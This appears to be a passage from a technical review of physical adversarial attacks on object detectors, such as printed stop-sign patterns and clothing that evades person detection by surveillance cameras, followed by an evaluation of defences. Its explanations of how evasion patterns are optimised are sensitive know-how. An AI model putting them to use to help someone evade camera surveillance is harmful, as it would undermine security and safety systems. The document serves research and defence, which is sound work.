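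Cilloni and colleagues write that attacks generally transfer to other detectors only in special cases or with "significantly invasive perturbations". People who share photos can't measure cos θ for a detector they have never run, so even if they add noise until the photo looks bad, they can't tell whether it is enough.

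## Printed patterns and clothing in front of real cameras

The attacks described so far edit an image file, but someone trying to hide from a surveillance camera can only change what is in front of it, for example by wearing or carrying an adversarial patch. Researchers have filmed printed patterns that made Faster R-CNN miss road signs and people in most frames of a video. But the success rates depend heavily on distance, viewing angle and the rule for counting a success, and some of the highest ones come from computer simulations.

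### Why faint perturbations do not survive a camera

A digital perturbation fits the pixels of one photo, but a printed one loses that fit as soon as the camera or the object moves. If a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 60° field of view, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans about 250 pixels from 5 m away but only 50 from 25 m. Each pixel at 25 m averages the light from an area that covered 5 by 5 pixels at 5 m, which reduces independent noise of 8 brightness levels to 1.6. The sign also appears only half as wide when seen from 60° to the side.

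Printing and light add further errors. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* that printers can reproduce only a limited range of colours and may shift even those. In their first experiments, a pattern also stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image.

A printed pattern also covers less of the scene than an attack on an image file can, since a pattern on clothing can't alter the wall behind a pedestrian. But it can use much stronger colours than an invisible perturbation. *ShapeShifter* allows a noticeable pattern as long as people can still recognise the stop sign underneath.

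### The dispute of 2017

By 2017, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had shown that many perturbed photos still fool an image classifier after printing. But they did not vary the distance or viewing angle, and a classifier is easier to fool than a detector. A classifier usually receives a picture that the object nearly fills, and it gives a single answer. A detector has to find the object at any size and anywhere in the picture, and Faster R-CNN examines many overlapping region proposals.

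Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth argued in the title of a 2017 paper that there was "NO need to worry" about adversarial examples in self-driving cars' detectors. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report in *Seeing isn’t Believing* that Lu and colleagues found that physical examples made for classifiers did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN in their standard configurations.

That finding supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A sign made to fool a classifier may well fail against a detector, but this is little evidence about signs made to fool the detector itself. Lu and colleagues also tested perturbations computed on the detector, which worked across sequences of digital images but mostly failed when printed. One altered stop sign did escape Faster R-CNN. According to the *ShapeShifter* paper, however, its perturbation was very large, and the sign stood out so poorly from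 the background that even people had trouble seeing it, which makes the detector's miss weak evidence of a successful attack.

In 2018, two groups clearly showed for the first time that a sign people could easily read would consistently fool a detector on camera.

### Averaging the loss over many simulated views

Both groups computed a single pattern on many simulated views at once. The technique is called expectation over transformation, and Anish Athalye and colleagues had developed it for image classifiers. In *ShapeShifter*, the program solves

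$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T}\big[L(M_t(x,\delta),\,y')\big]+c\,\lVert\delta-o\rVert^2$$

- δ is the pattern, and o is the picture of an ordinary stop sign.
- x is a background photo drawn at random from a set X.
- t is a random change of position, rotation and size from a set T.
- M_t changes the pattern in this way and pastes it into the background.
- L is the detector's loss for the wrong class y′ that the attacker wants, averaged over all proposals.
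- c sets how closely the pattern must resemble the ordinary sign. A smaller c gives a stronger but more conspicuous pattern.

The program can't compute the expectation exactly, so it samples a batch of views in each round and averages their gradients. Suppose that darkening one spot lowers the stop-sign score by 0.04 from 5 m and by 0.03 from 15 m, but raises it by 0.01 from the side. On average the score drops by 0.02, so the program darkens the spot even though this makes the attack slightly weaker from the side.

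The average can hide a failure, though. The table gives made-up confidences for an object under three patterns:

| Pattern | From 5 m | From 15 m | From the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, computed for 5 m only | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Expectation over transformation correctly rules out pattern A, but it ranks C above B, even though, at a detection threshold of 0.5, B hides the object in all three views and C leaves it detected from the side. The method also prepares the pattern only for the changes in T.

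### ShapeShifter's stop signs

*ShapeShifter* attacked a Faster R-CNN with an Inception v2 backbone, with full access to the model. The program could change only the red part of a stop sign, so the white word "STOP" stayed readable. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues computed strong and weak versions of three designs, one meant to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and one with no specified wrong class.

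The indoor test used 15 photos of each sign, taken from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away and at angles of up to 60°, and ignored detections with a confidence below 30%. For the strong "person" sign, the top label was "person" in 87% of the photos and something other than "stop sign" in 93%. The "sports ball" sign also avoided "stop sign" as the top label in 93% of the photos, but its top label was "sports ball" in only 40%. The sign without a target label avoided "stop sign" in 73%. The weak signs, which looked more like ordinary stop signs, did so in only 13% to 53%.

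These figures use a somewhat lenient rule for success, which allows the detector to return a stop-sign box as well if its score is lower. If any stop-sign box counts as a failure, the strong "person" sign succeeded in 12 of 15 photos instead of 14.

All three strong signs failed at 60°. Chen and colleagues say this is because they had not simulated the distortion at wide angles. Most photos were taken from easier angles, with 11 of the 15 positions within 15° of a frontal view.

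They then filmed the strong signs from a car that approached slowly across a car park, starting about 200 feet (61 m) away. An ordinary stop sign stood next to each printed one:

| Sign | Frames | Taken for a stop sign | Taken for something else | No detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| No target | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The detector recognised the ordinary sign in every frame, so distance and light can't explain the failures. In 71% of frames it did not detect the altered sign at all, although the attack was meant to produce a wrong label. Indoors, the same three signs went undetected in only 2 of 45 photos. Apparently, a pattern can prevent correct detection even when it is too weak to produce the intended wrong label.

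This is strong evidence that a printed object can fool a detector, but it comes from one video per sign. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 1,217 frames amount to far fewer independent tests. The signs also did poorly at fooling several other models, including three versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones.

### A poster made for another detector

Eykholt and colleagues wanted the stop sign to vanish. They attacked YOLOv2, which produces five boxes in each of 361 grid cells, and minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any of them:

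$$J=\max_{s,b}\,P(\text{stop sign}\mid s,b)$$

Here s is the grid cell and b is the box. When the program has lowered the highest score enough that another box scores higher, it targets that box next. The attack succeeds once the highest score is below the detection threshold.

They also added a penalty for large differences between neighbouring points of the pattern. Without it, the patterns were grainy and lost their effect at a distance, which is consistent with the pixel calculation above.

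One version was a poster that covered the whole sign, and the other consisted of two rectangular stickers. Eykholt and colleagues filmed each for several seconds from 30 feet (9 m) until the sign left the picture, and ran both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN on the videos. The table gives the share of frames without a stop-sign detection:

| | YOLOv2, poster | YOLOv2, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster | Faster R-CNN, stickers |
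|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

In the laboratory, the poster seems to have worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLOv2, the detector it was made for. But the confidence threshold for reporting a sign was 80% for Faster R-CNN and only 10% for YOLOv2. A frame in which Faster R-CNN detected the stop sign with 75% confidence therefore counted as a success for the poster. With the 30% threshold from *ShapeShifter*, the 85.9% success rate would probably be lower.

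Even under this lenient rule, Faster R-CNN still detected a stop sign in about 60% of the outdoor frames. Eykholt and colleagues note that a real vehicle would generally act on a majority of its predictions. By that standard, the poster would have failed outdoors against Faster R-CNN but succeeded against YOLOv2. Each video has only 209 to 249 frames of one sign, so the percentages could easily change with another location.

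### Backgrounds, poles and longer distances

Zhao and colleagues tried to explain why such attacks get weaker outdoors. Detectors learn from photos in which stop signs usually stand on a pole beside a road, and these surroundings may help them recognise the sign. Simulations with random backgrounds remove these cues and can make the attack look easier than it is.

Their program therefore searched the internet for plausible backgrounds and pasted the altered sign into them. In tests filmed from the front at distances of 5 to 25 m, this raised the average share of frames in which the attack worked from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN and from 31% to 53% on YOLOv3.

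They also changed the loss. For the hiding attack on YOLOv3, the program minimised

$$C+p+\frac{0.1}{f}$$

where C is the confidence that the box holds an object, p is the probability of the stop-sign class, and f measures how far the pattern changes the sign's features in a hidden layer. The last term rewards damage early in the network. It raised the success rate on YOLOv3 from 53% to 60%, a smaller gain than the one from better backgrounds.

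Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 67% of outdoor frames when it was on a pole and in 81% when it was not. Tests with a loose sign, or one propped against a wall, may therefore overstate the danger on a road. Simulation also overstated the attack's success. With the pole and an outdoor background, the simulated success rate was 74% for Faster R-CNN and 73% for YOLOv3, compared with filmed rates of 67% and 53%.

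The patterns covered only 20% to 25% of the sign, and Zhao and colleagues computed them separately for the two detectors. They filmed several styles from 25 m down to about 1 m and counted the frames in which the detector found no stop sign at a threshold of 0.5. For Faster R-CNN, patterns shaped like a butterfly or a logo worked in 87.8% of 614 outdoor frames. Reddish patterns that blended in with the sign were the least conspicuous and by far the weakest, working in 31.2% of 715 frames.

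Unlike *ShapeShifter*, the hiding attack on YOLOv3 worked at wide angles, with an average success rate of 83% at 60° and 60% from the front. Zhao and colleagues had included changes of perspective in their simulation. YOLOv3 recognised an unaltered sign about equally well from the side, so the wide angle itself did not cause the higher success rate. The attack also succeeded more often between 20 and 25 m (89%) than between 10 and 15 m (70%), where the detector has more detail to use.

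The opposite attack, which makes the model detect a stop sign in a poster that doesn't show one, worked best close up and from the front, presumably because the camera has to capture enough detail for the model to recognise the false sign.

In road tests by Zhao and colleagues at 6 and 30 km/h, the hiding attack worked in 60% to 75% of frames, but they don't break these results down by detector. They say their method has a longer range than *ShapeShifter*, at 25 m against 12 m, but the 12 m applies only to *ShapeShifter*'s indoor photos. Its videos started at about 61 m.

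### From flat signs to people

A person is harder to hide than a sign because cloth folds, arms cover parts of the pattern, and a patch on the chest can't be seen from behind. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé presented a printable patch that lowers YOLOv2's confidence in a person detection. The paper became a standard reference for later work, but the patch performed poorly in later comparisons.

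*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* attacks Faster R-CNN with one set of patterns intended for any person. Huang, Gao and colleagues trained the patterns on 200 photos of people. The program first attacks only the RPN, to reduce the number of good proposals. After 100 rounds, it adds the second stage's class scores and boxes to the loss. It also stretches and bends the patterns at random to imitate cloth, and keeps them close to ordinary pictures so they could pass as a printed design.

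The main test was a simulation with 20 virtual scenes, 3 levels of brightness and 18 camera positions, or 1,080 images for each design. The measure is the share of images in which the detector still labels the figure "person" with a confidence of at least 0.5. Huang and colleagues also tested versions without the attack on the RPN or without the simulated cloth, which shows what each part contributes. The results below are for a VGG-16 backbone and eight patterned areas on the figure, and lower values mean a stronger attack:

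| Version of the attack | Standing | Walking | Sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class scores only, rigid pattern (as in *ShapeShifter*) | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| RPN and second stage, rigid pattern | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Class scores only, simulated cloth | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| RPN and second stage, simulated cloth | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

Attacking both stages helps in every case, but simulating cloth helps far more. For a standing figure, simulating cloth lowers the detection rate by 0.52 or 0.59, while attacking both stages lowers it by 0.04 or 0.11. The patch method of Thys and colleagues, retrained under the same conditions, left detection rates of 0.77, 0.31 and 0.78, similar to those for the rigid patterns in the first two rows.

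Ordinary army camouflage barely changed the detection rate, which was 0.97 for a standing figure. With three patterned areas instead of eight, the rate was 0.39. Sitting figures were the hardest to hide because their posture covers some of the patterns. The patterns were also less effective in dim light because the camera captures them poorly.

Huang and colleagues then photographed and filmed volunteers of different builds, though the main text does not say how many. They took 18 photos of the wearer for each design, in several poses. With eight patterned areas, the same detector found a standing person in 17% of cases, compared with 7% in simulation. For a sitting person, the rate was lower in the photographs (22%) than in simulation (46%).

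In videos of volunteers walking towards the camera, the detector still found a person in 865 of 3,693 frames, or 23%. Motion blur, longer distances and wider angles weakened the effect.

The measure counts any label other than "person" as a success, much as the *ShapeShifter* tests counted any label other than "stop sign". The patterns in the simulation were meant to make the detector output "dog" or "bird". In sample frames from the videos, Faster R-CNN labels the wearers as dogs, so it still detects them.

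### Clothing optimised for a whole walk

A camera films a person for several seconds, and one detection may be enough to raise an alarm. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) address this in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. They optimise a shirt, trousers and a hat over simulated walks, with cloth that moves with the body. For a walk of T frames, the loss is

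$$L_{seq}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_tL_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\gamma L_t}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L_k}},\qquad \gamma=2$$

where L_t is the detector's confidence in the person in frame t. Frames in which the person is easy to detect get more weight. This corrects the flaw in the earlier example with three patterns. Pattern C had confidences of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.80. Its worst view now gets 70% of the weight, and its loss rises from 0.28 to 0.57. Pattern B stays at 0.30, so the program would now choose B.

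Zhou and colleagues generated the clothing pattern using YOLOv3 and also tested it on YOLOv8, YOLOX, SSD and Deformable DETR, but not on Faster R-CNN. They filmed the clothing indoors and outdoors from 12 directions, with cameras 2.5 to 3 m high, in clips of about three seconds. The paper does not give the number of wearers. The main text mentions 200 clips, while the supplement lists 192, with 48 for each of four versions of the clothing.

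A frame counts as a success if the detector's confidence is below 0.3 or its box overlaps the person with an IoU below 0.1. On YOLOv3, the full outfit succeeded in an average of 86.2% of filmed frames. A clip counts as a success only if both conditions hold in every frame, and 19 of the 48 clips (39.6%) met this standard. In the other 29, a system that reacts to a single frame might have detected the person.

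The two figures are compatible, but the detections must cluster in certain clips, perhaps those from unfavourable directions. If each of about 180 frames had an independent 86.2% chance of success, practically no clip would succeed throughout. Most of the other filmed tests report only a success rate per frame, which can't show this clustering.

Leaving out parts of the optimisation made the clothing less effective. Without the weighting over whole walks, it succeeded in 71.3% of frames, but only 2 of the 48 clips met the stricter standard. Without realistic cloth in the simulation, it succeeded in 56.6% of frames, and only one clip met the standard. Removing the hat reduced the success rate to 61.7% of frames, so the head seems to be an important cue for the detector.

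In simulation, the full outfit met the standard in 73.6% of clips, almost twice the share in filmed clips. The per-frame results were much closer, at 94.7% in simulation and 86.2% on film. Simulations may therefore predict results for the average frame reasonably well but greatly overstate how often someone gets past a camera undetected.

### Does a better pattern matter more than a larger one?

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) build camouflage clothing from a set of small tiles. Their program adjusts the coloured areas within each tile and chooses which tile goes where. Then it renders a person in the clothing from different distances and angles, in sun and rain, at dusk and at night. Its main loss is the detector's confidence in the person box that best matches the wearer.

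The tests cover ten detectors, including Faster R-CNN and two relatives of DETR. The detailed comparison uses YOLOv5 and 1,216 simulated images, and an attack succeeds there if the detector fails to find the wearer. *AdvTiles* had a success rate of 97.5%. The patch by Thys and colleagues had a rate of 12.6%, about the same as unoptimised random camouflage, at 12.8%.

Most of this difference seems to come from coverage. When Wang and colleagues repeated the Thys patch over the whole outfit, its success rate rose to 62.1%. The success rate of T-SEA, a 2023 patch designed to transfer between detectors, rose from 41.2% to 94.6%, and that of AdvReal, a more recent patch, rose from 72.5% to 97.2%. The new method is therefore barely more effective than an existing patch that covers the same area, but it looks more natural.

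The rates also need a baseline, because the detector misses some simulated people whatever they wear:

| Clothing | Missed at 3 m | Missed at 6 m | Missed at 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| Thys patch | 1.4% | 13.9% | 28.1% |
| T-SEA patch | 66.9% | 35.7% | 34.8% |
| AdvTiles | 95.9% | 93.0% | 60.8% |

At 9 m, the T-SEA patch was barely better than random camouflage. *AdvTiles* still had a clear effect, with a 60.8% success rate, but about half of those misses would probably have occurred without any attack. The detector also missed 49.3% of people in random camouflage from the side, compared with only 14.1% at 45°, so a high success rate from the side is less impressive than the same rate at 45°.

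AdvReal shows another problem with success rates. With its patch, the detector had a recall of 27.5% and a precision of 24.3%. With one wearer in each image, this implies about 330 correct person boxes and roughly 1,000 false ones. Some of the false boxes may be on the wearer but badly placed. Wherever they are, an alarm that responds to any person box would often still go off.

Comparisons between papers are even less certain, because a success rate depends on the garment, the detector and the camera position. AdvCaT, an earlier camouflage pattern, succeeded in 73.6% of the simulated images here but in 40.8% of frames in the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, who used another detector and a different range of camera angles.

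In the filmed test, people wore *AdvTiles*, AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage side by side, indoors and outdoors. Wang and colleagues report that *AdvTiles* had success rates above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The comparison with ordinary camouflage makes the result more convincing, but the main text does not give the number of people or frames.

### Shapes for infrared cameras

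A thermal camera records heat radiation instead of colour, so a printed colour pattern may have little effect on it. The Fourier-shape attack described earlier relies on outlines instead. A Fourier shape is a closed curve described by a sum of sine and cosine waves. A program can bend the curve smoothly by changing a few numbers, using a gradient to guide the changes as it would for pixels.

The attack cut Faster R-CNN's average precision on the infrared images from 1.0 to 0.2051. The original score means that the detector found every target and ranked no false box above a correct one, so the unaltered images must have been easy for it. Like mAP, average precision does not measure how many targets the detector missed. The result shows that an attack on Faster R-CNN can work without colour, but it is not directly comparable with the share of missed frames in the tests with stop signs and clothing.

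## Defences and how well they hold

Nearly all the attacks described so far were tested on unprotected detectors. A defender can retrain the detector, clean up the image before detection or check the output afterwards. Several defences stop attacks that were computed on the detector without the defence, some with little overhead. Far fewer have withstood attackers who know the defence, or patterns that cover most of the body.

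### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,y;W)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the program first looks for the small change to a photo that most raises the detector's loss, measured against the photo's correct boxes and labels. It usually does this with a few gradient steps, keeping the change to each colour value within a set limit. It then adjusts the detector's weights to lower the loss on the altered photo. With ten attack steps, each training step needs eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, say that extending this method directly to detectors takes a great deal of computation. The finished detector runs as fast as before.

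The protection from adversarial training depends heavily on which attacks the training included. In *AdROD*'s tests on a small YOLO model, training on patched stop signs cut the success rates of four stop-sign patches from 38–85% to 9–19%, while the mAP on ordinary photos fell from 56.2% to 53.9%. The same training gave no real protection against two patches worn by people, which succeeded in 68% and 65% of cases, compared with 69% and 59% without a defence.

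RobustDet, a related method from 2022, also changes the architecture. A small extra network estimates whether a photo contains a perturbation and mixes several sets of convolutional filters accordingly. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, adapted it to Faster R-CNN and tested it against 40 steps of PGD, with changes limited to 16 brightness levels. The attack left the ordinary detector with an mAP of 0.18% and the robust one with 6.2%. But the robust one scored only 19.8% on clean photos, against 30.2% for the ordinary version. Losing a third of the clean accuracy is a serious drawback when the detector still misses most objects under attack, although Chen and colleagues think better training settings could improve both of its scores.

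### Finding and removing patches

Other defences are designed to remove the patch from the image without changing the detector. They rely on the patch covering a limited area and looking different from its surroundings.

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) weakens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi measures entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels with a given value in a small window. A window of one uniform colour has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 64 equally common values has 6 bits. Jedi treats high-entropy areas as possibly adversarial and fills them with plausible image content. Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a separate network to mark patch pixels, completes the patch's outline and removes the area inside.

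The table shows attack success rates from the YOLO tests in *AdROD*. The last two columns give mAP on clean photos and running time relative to the bare detector.

| Defence | Square patch on a person | Rectangular patch on a person | Smooth patch on a stop sign | Clean mAP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 68.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 1 |
| LGS | 29.8% | 56.3% | 41.4% | 47.2% | 1.1 |
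| SAC | 12.4% | 63.5% | 37.5% | 55.8% | 5.6 |
| Jedi | 33.2% | 58.7% | 48.3% | – | – |

SAC works very well on the square patch and hardly at all on the rectangular one, presumably because its developers designed it mainly for squares with a noisy texture. The smooth patch has few sharp differences for LGS to detect, and LGS made the patch slightly more effective. LGS also lowers mAP by nine points because real objects have edges too.

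Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) caps the length of feature vectors inside the network, because the vectors at a patch's position tend to be unusually long. With a cap of 10, for example, it would multiply a vector of length 25 by 0.4. FNC requires no assumption about the patch's shape or size.

Removing suspicious areas can also hide people who aren't attacking anything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, dressed simulated people in random patterns. Faster R-CNN's average precision for people fell from 88.5% without a defence to 48.5% with SAC. SAC probably mistook the harmless clothes for a patch and deleted much of the person along with them.

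### Checking an object against its scene

A speed-limit sign at a zebra crossing is suspicious if stop signs usually stand there. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, used this idea to build a check for Faster R-CNN:

1. The program collects the second stage's features for every proposal and for the scene as a whole.
2. An additional network passes information between the proposals and from the scene to each proposal. It records how much each message changes a proposal's features. These records and the features themselves form the proposal's context profile.
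3. The program sends the profile to an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each class has its own auto-encoder, trained on the profiles that normally go with that class.
4. If the reconstruction error is too large, the program raises an alarm.

The background class also has an auto-encoder, so the check can respond to vanishing attacks. If the second stage classifies a pedestrian as background, the background auto-encoder receives a profile unlike those it has learned to reconstruct.

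Li and colleagues measure how well a defence detects attacks with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the defence rates an attacked example as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Against digital vanishing attacks, their own defence had an AUC of 0.981 on PASCAL VOC and 0.984 on COCO. Feature squeezing, which compares the outputs before and after simplifying the colours and smoothing the image, reached only 0.620 and 0.682.

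Explicitly comparing the objects in a scene added less than 0.01 to the AUC in this result. A version that used only each proposal's own features, which also reflect some of the surroundings, already had an AUC of 0.976 on both datasets. The comparison helped more against wrong labels, where it raised the AUC on PASCAL VOC from 0.866 to 0.938.

A check with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. In a test with 1,000 altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN had misclassified, the check caught 54% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 74% at 1%. These rates are per region, so if each photo has 50 regions on untouched objects, a 1% rate produces one false alarm in every two photos on average.

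The check doesn't alter Faster R-CNN's weights, so the detector's own clean accuracy stays the same. But it can examine only what the RPN proposes. Li and colleagues exclude attacks on the RPN from their threat model, writing that none existed, although the Stealth algorithm dates from 2017 and R-AP from 2018. In Li and colleagues' vanishing tests, fewer than 1% of the attacked objects had no proposal left, but those attacks targeted the second stage.

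### Comparing detection with segmentation

Chen and colleagues look for disagreement between two models. One is an ordinary detector. The other performs instance segmentation, meaning that it outlines each object pixel by pixel. A self-driving car may run both anyway. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. With n matches, N_det detected objects and N_seg outlined objects, the consistency score is

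$$C=\frac{2n}{N_{det}+N_{seg}}$$

This is a shorter form of the harmonic mean that Chen and colleagues use. If the detector returns 10 boxes, the other model outlines 8 objects and 7 of them match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. The program flags the photo if C is below a chosen threshold.

The check works only if an attack affects the two models differently, so Chen and colleagues first measured how well attacks transfer between eleven models on driving photos from BDD100K. The table shows mAP for perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, again with a limit of 16 levels. Mask R-CNN and Mask2Former are segmentation models.

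| Model tested | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 30.2% | 0.18% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3% | 7.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin Transformer | 31.8% | 17.0% |
| Mask2Former | Swin Transformer | 21.0% | 9.4% |

As in the DAG experiments, sharing a backbone mattered more than sharing a detection procedure. RetinaNet, which shared the backbone, lost more accuracy than either of the Faster R-CNN models with a different backbone.

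Chen and colleagues found that the check worked better with two similar models than with two that had different backbones. The best pairs reached an AUC of 99.9%. The attack damaged both models but produced different false boxes in each, so their outputs hardly matched. Pairs of less similar models did somewhat worse, though all had an AUC above 85%.

These results come from attacks that maximised the whole training loss and typically filled the output with false objects. An attack that only made one object vanish would be much harder to notice. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and the attack removes one pedestrian from the detector's output only. C falls from 1 to 18/19, or about 0.95. In one of the tested pairs, clean photos had an average score of 0.91, so no sensible threshold would flag this photo. Checking each unmatched object would be more sensitive, but it would also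 flag every ordinary disagreement between the models.

Chen and colleagues tested only one printed attack, a stop sign made with the *ShapeShifter* method, on a single drive. As their car approached, the detector failed at 25 m and 20 m, but the segmentation model still found the sign and the check logged the attack.

The two models together take up 350 MB and process 20 frames per second, compared with 643 MB and 11 frames per second for the RobustDet version of Faster R-CNN. Chen and colleagues report that their consistency check detected 99.9% of attacks and RobustDet only 19%. That comparison is unfair to RobustDet, which counts as successful only if its output is close to the correct one, while the consistency check only has to raise an alarm.

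### Coded outputs that reveal a disturbance

Görnhardt and colleagues change how the detector represents classes, which requires neither a second model nor training on attacked images. The network predicts the bits of a codeword instead of producing one output per class. The codewords come from a Hadamard matrix, so any two differ in exactly half their bits.

Suppose there are three classes with the codewords 1010 for person, 1100 for dog and 1001 for background. The network predicts each bit separately, as a number between 0 and 1. The decoder then looks for the class probabilities that fit these numbers best and measures how much they have to be corrected:

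| Region | Predicted bits | Decoded result | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pavement | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 87% background | 0.2 |
| Attacked pedestrian | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 87% background | 1.4 |

The decoder calls both regions background with the same confidence. But every codeword starts with a 1, so the low first bit in the second row contradicts all three classes, and the correction is seven times as large. An ordinary detector would have no such contradiction to measure. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the published decoder.)

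Low-confidence objects have larger corrections even in clean photos. The best version of the check on Faster R-CNN therefore predicts the normal correction from the confidence and flags unusual deviations. On PASCAL VOC, it had an AUC of about 94% for attacks that invented objects, changed labels or caused errors of any kind, but only 70.6% for vanishing attacks. One likely reason is that the score averages over objects, and a vanishing attack leaves fewer of them to examine.

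Feature squeezing did better on vanishing attacks, with an AUC of 83.5%, but needed three times the computation. The coded detector needed almost no more computation than an ordinary Faster R-CNN, and its average precision on clean photos was 40.4% instead of 41.0%. All these AUC figures pool perturbation limits from a quarter of a brightness level to 16 levels, and the weakest perturbations probably do little harm. Even so, an AUC of 70.6% is too low for an alarm that has to catch most vanishing attacks without constant false alarms.

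### A detector that changes from frame to frame

An attacker's gradient is useful only if the model used to compute it resembles the one in operation. AdROD therefore generates new detectors while the system runs. A small network uses random numbers to compute two narrow matrices for each layer it modifies, then adds their product to the layer's original weights. For a layer of 512 by 512 weights, two matrices with a narrow side of 4 have 4,096 entries in total, compared with 262,144 in the full weight matrix. The same random numbers determine how the program shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image, and training teaches each new detector to cope with its own shuffling.

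Both kinds of variation are necessary. In tests on YOLO, varying the weights alone reduced a patch's success rate from 72.8% to 61.3%, and shuffling alone reduced it to 49.8%. Doing both reduced it to 19.5%.

The system has two modes. AdROD-I runs several generated detectors on every frame and gives extra attention to places where their objectness scores disagree. AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and tracks the objects it finds. If an object vanishes abruptly for three frames, AdROD-II starts generating detectors to look for it.

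The Faster R-CNN version used a MobileNetV3 backbone and faced an outdoor attack with a patch on a stop sign:

| | No defence | 2 generated detectors | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AdROD-I | 63.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Attack success, AdROD-II | 63.5% | 13.7% | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| Clean mAP, AdROD-I | 25.2% | 22.3% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

This is a large reduction for a loss of three points of mAP, but the patch in this test was not designed with the defence in mind. The count of successful attacks includes wrong labels and badly placed boxes as well as missed signs.

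The running times are known only for YOLO. With ten generated detectors, AdROD-I takes 13 times as long as the bare detector. AdROD-II adds 3% in normal operation and takes about five times as long on average under attack. AdROD-II starts its search only when the detector loses an object it had already detected, so the search never starts if a pattern hides the object from the moment it comes into view and keeps it hidden.

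### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, even one not yet invented, can change the result by more than a stated amount.

Chiang and colleagues introduced median smoothing for detectors as a defence against perturbations of limited L2 norm. It works with any detector and requires no retraining. The method adds random noise to many copies of the photo, runs the detector on each and takes the median of the outputs. Detectors return lists of varying length, so the method has to convert them into comparable numbers before taking the median. In a simple case, each list could be reduced to a single number, such as the highest confidence of any person box that matches a fixed area of the photo.

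Let q_p(x) be the value below which a share p of these confidences falls when the program adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to photo x. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ with an L2 norm of at most ε, then

$$q_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;q_{0.5}(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The inequality holds because the noisy copies of the two photos overlap heavily. Moving the centre of the noise by ε can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount.

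If σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125, with pixel values from 0 to 1, then Φ(−ε/σ) = Φ(−0.5) = 0.31, so the median confidence after any permitted attack is at least the 31st percentile before it. If that percentile is 0.62 and the detection threshold is 0.5, no permitted attack can hide the person from the detector. For ε = 0.25, the lower bound is the 16th percentile. If that is only 0.45, detection is no longer guaranteed, though an attack may still fail.

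Averaging instead of taking the median would give a weaker guarantee, because a few extreme outputs can move an average a long way.

The limit in this example is very small, since an L2 norm of 0.125 on a 640 by 640 photo is a typical change of 0.03 brightness levels. Xu and colleagues hid pedestrians with perturbations that had norms of up to 2.0. To cover those with the same percentiles, σ would have to be 4, and no detector would find a person in an image with noise whose standard deviation is four times the whole brightness range. A printed patch is even harder to cover, because changing 100 by 100 pixels by 100 levels gives a norm of 68.

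The guarantee also applies only to the median over noisy copies, not to the original detector, and it can't help with a person whom the noise already hides. The program estimates the percentiles from a finite number of copies, so it needs a margin for sampling error. Using a thousand copies means running the detector a thousand times per photo.

Masking gives another kind of guarantee against patches. A program covers different parts of a photo in turn and runs the detector on each masked copy. If one mask hides the whole patch, the detector's output on that copy is the same whatever the patch looks like. The patch fails if the detector still finds the pedestrian in that copy and the program keeps the box. ObjectSeeker, published by Xiang and colleagues in 2023, is a certified defence of this type against vanishing attacks.

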